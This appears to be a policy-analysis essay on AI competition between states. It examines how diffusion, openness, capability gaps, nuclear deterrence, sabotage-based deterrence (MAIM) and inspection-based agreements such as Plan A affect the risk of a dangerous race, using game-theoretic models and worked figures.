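Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about gaps because a trailing competitor in their model causes no harm unless it wins, and a larger lead always lets the leader be more careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a losing state can also cause a disaster. This seems more realistic for AI, since a careless deployment could do great harm even if its owner gained nothing. Even a model well behind the frontier can be capable enough to tempt its owner to deploy it carelessly, as Kimi K3's hacking results suggest.

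### Would openness make the race safer?

A leader can deliberately speed up diffusion by publishing its work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably beneficial, but that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could tighten competition just before advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down.

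Stafford and colleagues suggest when this closeness effect might be outweighed. If two hostile states already have usable but dangerous technology, openness that lets the laggard catch up could reduce the risk. If the laggard is too far behind to compete, the same openness could make it a capable rival and dramatically increase the risk. Openness also makes leads temporary, which gives a leader a reason to use its lead before it disappears, even at greater risk.

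Sharing safety techniques can also backfire, because people take more risks when a technology becomes safer. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most capable version if the risk of disaster is below about 17 percent per attempt. Above about 20 percent, they can settle into a pattern where neither deploys while one is behind. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely. Once the risk is low enough that both states deploy anyway, every further improvement helps. This is a reason to share safety research that makes a large difference and to be more careful about sharing small improvements.

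A leader can also share discoveries in exchange for a laggard's promise to stay out of the race. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), when the rewards for leading are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. The leader therefore needs to make the offer while the gap is in that range.

### When does a lead buy caution?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the gap between two states and calculates how it affects each one. Each state chooses whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. The harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of a safe win, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster only leaves everyone with nothing.

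For each gap, the paper's formulas show how bad loss of control has to be before each side prefers to pause. The unit is the value of winning safely. The figures below are for a race in which the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small role:

| Gap | Leader's chance if both pause | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
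|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

As the gap grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose both sides think losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win is good. If they are level, both pause when they trust each other, with no risk of losing control, and both race when they don't, with a 15 percent risk. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, and the overall risk of losing control is about 6 percent. A large lead therefore prevents both the worst outcome, in which both race, and the best one, in which both pause.

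The prize effect can restore the best outcome. If the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing and the capability gap stays at 0.2, the laggard is willing to pause once loss of control is 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is three times as bad, as before, both sides pause without having to trust each other. The safest combination in this model is a wide gap in capability and a narrow gap in benefits. Diffusion tends to narrow both, but a leader could share the benefits separately by giving rivals money, medicines or cheap AI services without the means to build the AI. This would be easier with medicines than with AI services, since rivals can distil a model they are allowed to use.

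The figures depend heavily on the inputs. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, and they let the states choose only once. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a pause currently look limited, but argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control.

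The model is also less reliable for very distant laggards. With a gap of 0.6, the laggard has only a 1 percent chance of winning, but it still races unless loss of control is more than about four times as bad as a safe win is good. This is because, in the model, the laggard spends nothing to race and its carelessness does harm only if it wins. A real laggard has to pay for chips and staff, and it could suffer from its own failed deployments. Stafford and colleagues are therefore probably right that a laggard with little chance of success will usually stop taking such risks.

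The safety of a race depends on more than the size of the lead. A leader can usually be cautious if its rival couldn't overtake it even by taking shortcuts. The laggard is likely to race hard if it sees losing as nearly as bad as disaster and its technology is already good enough to give it a chance of winning. It is likely to give up if that chance is tiny or if it finds losing acceptable.

If diffusion is slow, a laggard can pass through all these situations in a single takeoff. It starts close to the leader, then falls far enough behind to need a shortcut, and then too far behind for any shortcut to work. A government that expected this would be most tempted to gamble, or to sabotage the leader, before it was too late for either to work. In Gan's example, much of the gap opens in the last three months, so the laggard might have only weeks to decide.

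## Does fast diffusion preserve deterrence?

A government that fears falling hopelessly behind has less reason to gamble or to sabotage its rival if it can still threaten nuclear retaliation, however good the rival's AI becomes. The argument that fast diffusion protects this ability has three premises:

A. Nuclear deterrence works as long as each side can retaliate after an attack.

B. Only a large technological gap could take that ability away.

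C. Fast diffusion prevents such a gap.

Premise A is the usual explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whichever side attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. But this threat protects only what a state would risk destruction to defend, such as its territory or government, so rivals can still pressure it on smaller matters.

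Premises B and C are weaker. Deterrence might survive slow diffusion because hiding a missile takes much less technology than finding one. It might also fail under fast diffusion if two equal rivals each learned to find the other's missiles.

### What a disarming strike requires

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy its weapons, stop it from ordering their use or intercept them in flight. In November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discussed with 80,000 Hours how AI might help with each task:

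| Target | How AI could help the attacker | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites | A vast, noisy ocean, quiet engines, and decoys that play recordings of submarines |
| Mobile launchers | Searching satellite images faster than human analysts can | Netting, tunnels, dummy vehicles and frequent moves |
| Missiles in flight | Predicting their paths and telling warheads from decoys | Less than 30 minutes to act, and decoys that cost less than interceptors |
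| Command systems | Finding software flaws that delay or block an order to retaliate | Separate backup networks and bunkers 700 metres underground |

Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead.

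The attacker has to overcome all these defences at once. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each:

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 105 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 99% | 35% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If one escaped and missile defences stopped 95 percent of its warheads, ten would still get through. The attacker's failures would be linked, since a decoy that fools its software once may fool it repeatedly. For a given average success rate, this makes both complete success and very large failure more likely than the table suggests.

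The attacker can't easily find out which row of the table applies to it. To be 95 percent confident that its system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row. It can test some parts, for instance by tracking its own submarines. But it can't rehearse the whole strike, and placing malware in a rival's nuclear network as a test could look like the start of a real strike. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country by trusting that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon.

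Experts disagree about how close to perfect a strike has to be to weaken deterrence. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves nothing useful, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long treated limiting damage as worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect strike possible.

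### Could a fast takeoff overcome these obstacles?

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks that expense has protected nuclear arsenals more than physics has. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leading country. That country could then afford satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A separate post by Pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, equates a decisive strategic advantage with the ability to disable every other arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage.

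His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side has to spend to cancel out a dollar of the other's spending. The defence loses if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but wins if the interceptor costs only $100,000. A country with good enough interceptors then no longer has to destroy every missile before launch.

But his example requires a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's cost. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only bring it down to the cost of the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious given his own evidence, the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and administration, which AI could largely automate, make up 49 to 69 percent of their spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent.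 This may be possible, because the price of components includes a lot of engineering work. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

The time needed to deploy new weapons also makes it harder for a leader to undermine deterrence. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. Suppose a leader with a six-month lead needs three years to launch its satellites and interceptors. A follower that gets the same AI six months later still has two and a half years to respond, and it can see the launches. It could also immediately start using netting, dummy launchers and faster trucks, none of which need advanced AI.

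An advance that needs no construction is more dangerous. The United States already collects more images and signals than its analysts can process. If better AI suddenly extracted the positions of mobile launchers from this data, China might not know, so it would have no reason to move its launchers differently. Winter-Levy calls the period before China adapts a window of vulnerability. The US military would still have to test the system and rewrite its plans before it could exploit such a window, and he expects this to take much longer than the breakthrough itself.

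*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) takes the possibility of a breakthrough more seriously. It argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists would keep inventing new weapons faster than others could respond. A defender cannot prepare decoys against a method nobody has thought of. This argument is hard to refute, but also hard to evaluate without knowing what the method would be. The researcher Edward Geist has argued that some of the search problems may be too hard to compute even for very advanced AI, and Winter-Levy is unsure whether to go that far.

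### Equal rivals can both be vulnerable

Premise B leaves out the balance between finding weapons and hiding them. If AI made weapons much easier to find and both sides had equally capable AI, diffusion would have closed the capability gap between them, but each could destroy the other's arsenal by striking first. In a crisis, each would then have a reason to strike before the other did.

If AI helps hiders more than finders, diffusion has the opposite effect. Geist thinks AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. A follower that obtained deception tools quickly would be safer, even if its rival had them too. So whether diffusion stabilizes deterrence depends on whether surveillance or deception tools spread, and the two may spread at different speeds.

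A state's fear that it could not retaliate can seriously weaken deterrence, even if its weapons would survive an attack. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) expects states that lack this confidence to use AI in riskier ways. A government that feared losing its weapons within minutes might let software decide whether an attack had begun, or allow local commanders to launch without further orders.

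A state that relies on automated warning to protect its ability to retaliate can make accidental war more likely. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely detected incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement and reported a malfunction. An officer who had come to trust the system might have reported an attack.

### What did the nuclear monopoly give the United States?

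The early nuclear era suggests that sole possession of a vastly superior weapon does not necessarily lead to domination. From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

Winter-Levy attributes American restraint partly to norms and politics. The country's leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise American nuclear attack, and they wanted neither another war nor the reputation of an aggressor. But the United States also had only nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, according to declassified figures, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. It is therefore hard to tell whether the United States chose not to dominate or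 was unable to.

The years after the monopoly are a better test of restraint. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 bombs, while the Soviet Union had around 120 and few aircraft that could deliver them to American cities. The United States still did not attack, so a country with a large advantage evidently doesn't always use it.

This should reassure a rival of the leading AI power only a little. An AI lead might offer several means of coercion, whereas the atomic bomb offered one, and some of them would kill far fewer people. Pimpale suggests that very accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends that strategists learn from Cold War thinking on deterrence but choose carefully which parts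 to apply to AI.

### When falling behind is a reason to attack

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly because it would not last. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build a bomb. In the early 1960s, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme before its first test. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats such episodes as precedents for attacks on a rival's AI projects.

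James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why two governments might fight even though both would prefer a deal. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger. Its rival may therefore fight while it still has a chance of winning.

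Suppose two countries, a leader and a laggard, are competing over stakes worth 10 this year and 90 in all later years combined. If the laggard goes to war now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning everything and loses 20 from the fighting either way, so its expected gain is 30. If it waits, the leader can give it up to 10 this year, but after that will concede only what the laggard could then gain by fighting.

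| Laggard's later chance of winning a war | Most it can expect from waiting | Expected from war now |
|---|---|---|
| Still 50%, because AI diffuses | 35 | 30 |
| 5%, because the gap has grown | 10 | 30 |

In the second row, the laggard attacks. Both sides would do better if the leader could commit to handing over 30 of the later 90, but it can't. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers one possible commitment, in which the United States would design an AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and prevents anyone from building an AI without this rule. He doubts that the United States would constrain itself that much.

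The damage from war matters as much as the shift in power. If war did more than 40 in damage to the laggard, the laggard would accept the 10 even in the second row. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which helps explain why nuclear powers have avoided preventive wars against each other. The laggard is more tempted to attack if it believes it can stop the leader with less harm to itself, such as through a cyberattack.

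Although fast diffusion removes the laggard's motive in this example, it can give the leader one. A leader that expects to lose its advantage within months has the same reason to act quickly that Russell gave in the 1940s.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose turning the temptation to sabotage into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for domination through superintelligence, because each expects its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres.

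Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore doesn't require a second strike or an identifiable saboteur. It does require rivals to detect a dangerous project in time, agree roughly on what counts as dangerous, and stop it without starting a larger war, and critics doubt that they can do any of these.

Jason Ross Arnold objects that states may not notice a rival's progress until after a sudden jump. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on AI companies, whose security is poor, and that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. But seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. The building would look the same if a company moved half its chips from serving customers to automated research. Spies have also missed much more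 conspicuous projects. Three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The proposed threshold is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the gap at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if they could check each other's projects. Delaney also objects that the leader could advance in steps too small to provoke anyone. For example, a laboratory could raise AI's share of its research from 30 percent to 50 and then 80 without crossing an obvious line.

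Vague thresholds can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. If verbal warnings fail, a small act of sabotage can show where the threshold is. This works only if there is time for a warning and a reply, so it suits a takeoff of several years much better than one of several months.

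The risk of escalation is the hardest objection to answer. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state might attack because it has poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race itself creates this danger and that MAIM reduces it by making responses more predictable. They are right that the motive for sabotage would exist without MAIM, but a state that has announced its readiness to attack may feel obliged to do so even when it is unsure how far its rival has got.

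Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the milder responses may also disappear, because AI could help companies find and fix their own security flaws until cyberattacks no longer worked. That would leave only missile strikes, and a mistaken strike on a data centre could start a nuclear war. They can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater nuclear risk, and nobody else seems to have a reliable way to compare them.

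Rehman and colleagues also question whether sabotage deters at all, since a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions, giving others time to decide what to do. This makes MAIM more a way of delaying superintelligence than of preventing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such regime to be temporary, because better algorithms and training spread over many small sites will gradually make big data centres less necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja also intend it to last only some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

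Delaney roughly estimates the probability that MAIM will happen, taking China as the country that falls behind. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if only the United States develops superintelligence. If it does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they illustrate how several steps can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all happen.

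Diffusion makes sabotage less likely. If China is confident that it can match the leader within months, or steal its models, it has no need to risk a war by sabotaging it. MAIM also gives states a reason to keep such theft possible. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters should oppose the highest level of security at AI companies, because rivals need to be able to observe the companies' work and interfere with it. The same weak security would also let others steal the models.

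### Is the prize worth racing for?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing may be less likely to produce a decisive advantage than its advocates believe, though they call the question open. They imagine AI capability advancing through numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level, a state can control everyone one level below. It is at least as plausible that a state at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

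They then list obstacles to getting 15 levels ahead. If progress at the frontier becomes steadily harder, catching up is easier than leading. A rival that sees itself losing can turn to theft, sabotage or military attack. An intelligence explosion fast enough to defeat these responses might also be too fast for the leader to control, in which case no country would hold the advantage. They don't consider any of these arguments conclusive. The argument from diminishing returns is the most vulnerable, since it could fail if AI systems keep finding better algorithms for their successors.

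To show what follows for a government's decision, they assign points to the outcomes. The original numbers represent the view of those who favour racing, and the revised ones include the risks of a race and the doubts about the prize:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Original payoff | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |
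| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with the revised numbers it still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on their claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. With these payoffs, holding back has to reduce the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for instance from 90 percent to below 60. The exact threshold isn't meaningful, because they intend the payoffs only as a ranking.

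In 2025 they thought such influence was realistic because no true race had begun. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models. Some of this evidence has since weakened because the United States has tightened its restrictions on rented chips and tried to stop distillation.

### From a model to a military capability

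Premise C assumes that a follower with a similar model has similar military power. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an organization has to change to use it. Few countries adopted aircraft carriers as the United States did, although everyone knew what they were. Carriers were expensive, and a navy built around battleships had to retrain its crews and rethink how it fought.

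AI models are much cheaper to copy than ships, but using them in war still requires suitable data, trained staff and trusted procedures, and militaries are cautious about adopting them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz identifies the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems as a major obstacle to its adoption by American forces. He also expects people to trust AI too much or too little. Early enthusiasm may lead them to rely on a system that doesn't work well, and later they may distrust one that does.

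Delays in military adoption affect both sides. A leader that is months ahead in AI may need years to turn that lead into the ability to launch a disarming strike, which gives its rival time. But downloading an equally good model does not by itself protect a follower's missiles. If the leader's armed forces adopt AI in one year and the follower's take four, the follower can be three years behind militarily even with no lag in diffusion. Deterrence is more robust than this comparison suggests only because the follower can use its best defences without reorganizing its army, for example by hiding missile trucks under bridges.

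### What diffusion gives to small groups

The diffusion that keeps rival states close in capability also gives AI to people who are much harder to deter. A nuclear threat works against a government with cities to lose, but not against a terrorist group with no territory or a criminal nobody can identify. Hendrycks and colleagues worry particularly that widely available AI could help such people hack critical infrastructure or engineer viruses. Their strategy therefore combines deterrence between states with efforts to keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone else.

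Giving more groups access to a dangerous capability can raise the risk of disaster even if nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose ten governments can cause a disaster, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is about 1 percent. If 10,000 groups have the same capability and each is ten times less likely to use it, the yearly risk is about 63 percent. These figures assume that the groups act independently and that defences do not improve.

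Small groups may also adopt AI faster than armies do. A hacker who downloads a model doesn't have to follow procurement rules or rewrite doctrine. Horowitz found that suicide bombing, which is cheap but requires an organization to change how it works, spread more readily among newer militant groups than among long-established ones.

Defences can improve if dangerous capabilities take time to spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She doubts that governments can stop capabilities from spreading, since the cost of reproducing them keeps falling, but governments can use the buffer to prepare. For example, if the best closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, companies can use it to repair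 their own systems before an open model can find the same flaws.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, so the buffer for hacking is about that long. This may be enough time to fix widely used software, but hospitals and water companies often take longer to install the fixes. Protection against engineered viruses could take years, because it involves stockpiling protective equipment and passing new laws on the sale of synthetic DNA. The buffer also helps only if defenders know it has started, which they won't if a company keeps a new capability secret.

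Fast diffusion most clearly helps deterrence and hurts adaptation when research speeds up too. If both became ten times faster, two rival states would be no further apart in capability than before, but in Gan's model a six-month lag would shrink to 18 days. If open models followed the same pattern, hospitals and water companies would have 18 days to prepare instead of six months, and AI would speed up only some of their work.

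AI can spread to rival states without spreading as quickly to criminals and terrorists. If China's developers stopped releasing their best models, criminals and terrorists would have to wait longer for similar capabilities, but China would stay about as close to the United States as before. This would preserve much of the benefit for deterrence and lengthen the buffer, as long as the developers could also prevent their models from being stolen.

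## Can international agreements prevent a race, and how long would they hold?

Governments could avoid many of these dangers by agreeing not to race. Slow diffusion makes such an agreement more necessary, because the leader might otherwise pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. Few governments would have to sign, since few could build the most advanced systems, but the leader would be giving up a large and perhaps decisive advantage. Fast diffusion makes an agreement less necessary, and the leader would give up little, because it would have lost most of its advantage anyway. But many more countries and companies would have to join, and any of them could cheat.

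If diffusion goes far enough, any agreement may fail. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to a proposed treaty, points out that AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only the computers of a university department. Inspectors can find a data centre that large, but they could hardly search every university.

The size of the gap between rivals also determines what an agreement has to achieve. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, rivals who are level may lack only trust, and inspections could substitute for it. When the gap is wide, inspections may only confirm that the laggard is racing, so the leader would also have to offer the laggard something in return for stopping.

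### What would deter a secret AI programme?

A leader can also pause alone, but in Gan's simulations the follower overtakes it if the pause lasts more than 12 months. A joint 12-month pause is only slightly safer, with a 27 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 29 percent, but it can be extended, and after 24 months the risk falls to 7 percent. But if the follower's takeoff stays dangerous after the leader has finished its own, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

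Gan models the agreement as a game between two governments that promise to stop capability research and continue safety research. Each can keep its promise or secretly advance. The payoffs are the same as in his example of a winner-take-all prize: 2.5 each if both keep the promise, 1.0 each if both advance, and, if only one advances, 3.2 for that government and 0.6 for its rival.

Without inspections, both governments would therefore advance. Inspections change this because a government that discovers a secret programme can restart its own, and it has good reason to, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But it has to restart within the response window, after which restarting would be too late. If the follower cheats, this window is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. If the leader cheats, Gan assumes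 a window of 12 months.

Suppose inspectors discover secret programmes at an average rate of m per month. Their chance of discovering one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheating government gets 1.0 if they do and 3.2 if they don't, so keeping the promise pays as long as:

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires m to be at least 0.383/w, or about 0.032 discoveries a month for a 12-month window. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme and would have only a 32 percent chance of doing so in time. That is enough because a cheat would lose 1.5 if caught in time and gain only 0.7 otherwise.

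The price of inspections sets an upper limit. Each government pays 27 times m, and pausing together is worth only 1.5 more to it than racing. Neither will therefore accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if the m that deters cheating is no higher than this:

0.383/w ≤ 0.056

The window must therefore last at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. It starts at 12 months, well above that minimum. Inspections reduce the agreement's value to each government by about 0.86, to 1.64, compared with 1.0 for a race.

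This level of inspection deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but one that cheats anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing its chance to 10 percent would take six times as many inspections, at a cost of about 5.2, more than three times what either government gains from the agreement. Even with good inspections, both governments will cheat if each expects the other to.

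### Why the response window shrinks

While both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but they keep building data centres. In Gan's calibration, each country's computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close the same gap, so it catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries needed per month | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
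|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, when the agreement is worth no more than a race. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but they would cost more than the governments gain. The capability gap would not change, so anyone who watched only that gap might think the agreement was as safe as on its first day.

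The governments also need time to act on what inspectors find. If restarting development takes one month, the agreement can hold only until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and if it takes two months, only until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Inspectors also have to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on. At the start, discovering a secret programme after ten months would be soon enough, but a follower that began cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader within ten months.

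If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can hold until at least month 31.8 of the 36-month pause that Gan considers, but if they cost twice as much, it can't start. The governments could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check this. That would extend the agreement to month 25.5 by making the pause safer and so more valuable. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the original agreement would last only until month 10.9.

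### Near-equal rivals need more inspection

A follower that does its own research leaves a paused leader less time to respond than one that mostly copies. Gan compares followers that all start six months behind:

| Diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress | Response window at the start | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | month 8.0 |
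| 41% | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | cannot start |
| None, with equal computing power | 4.4 months | cannot start |

Deterring the last follower takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as deterring the first. If inspections cost half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, and even these two countries could begin an agreement.

If the countries are equal in capability, a country that cheats takes the lead at once. Gan therefore asks how far it must advance in secret before its lead is decisive. If it needs 12 months' worth of normal progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If it needs nine months' worth, the agreement can hold until month 5.7, and if it needs only six months' worth, the agreement can't start.

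Fast diffusion can make an agreement harder to start by keeping countries close, but it can also make one easier by reducing the value of strategic control. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, if diffusion had always been twice as fast, the gap would be half as wide and the follower would catch up in six months, too soon for an agreement to start. But if control were also worth 3 instead of 4, the critical window would fall to 4.6 months and an agreement could start.

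### The dates depend on invented stakes

Gan's value for control is only an illustration. His formulas give these results for other values, with everything else unchanged:

| Value of control | Critical window | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | both pause without inspections |
| 2.5 | none | no inspections can deter cheating |
| 3 | 4.6 months | about month 30 |
| 4 (Gan's value) | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
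| 5 | 8.1 months | about month 14 |
| 8 | 8.9 months | about month 11 |

When control is worth 2.5, cheating is tempting. A government that discovered cheating would rather wait than join a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible.

The same problem appears when the race is very dangerous. Gan's main game assumes that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and a joint pause 10 percent. His takeoff simulations put these risks at 80 and 2.3 percent, and with those figures the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. By month 6.1, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat of a response to work, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. But if AI is much less dangerous than Gan assumes, the governments gain too little from pausing. In his low-risk case, the agreement can hold only until month 0.1.

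The dates also depend on how the countries would share control after a race. Gan assumes equal shares. If the leader instead expects 60 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so the agreement lasts only until month 2.9.

Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive position as soon as it passes the paused leader. Yet in his simulation of a 36-month pause, the follower passes the leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has no reason to cheat in this way. The dates are therefore best read as examples. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it requires only that countries keep adding chips during the pause and can use them for research if they cheat.

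### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out as a scenario in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance under a limit that they raise together, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast.

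According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can inspect. New chips are easier to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. The paper estimates that the governments would find 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and the huge power use of large data centres. The equipment for monitoring the data centres would take another year or two to develop.

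In an August interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described two kinds of data centre. Some would only run finished models for customers, whose use would stay private. Slow connections between the chips would make these centres very inefficient for training. The others would do research and training and publish all of it. Outside scientists could then check whether companies were following the rules, so oversight would not depend on a small regulator that companies might influence.

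Plan A would give away the American lead, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months. Publishing the research would help companies in several countries reach the frontier. Kokotajlo wants this because he fears that one country, or one person, could otherwise control all the most powerful AI. The agreement would therefore require very fast diffusion.

This makes Plan A harder to sustain in one respect. If China had caught up, the United States would have less time to respond to cheating, and Plan A's pause lasts five years, much longer than the agreement in Gan's main example. But if all training is public, open cheating at a known data centre would be obvious almost immediately.

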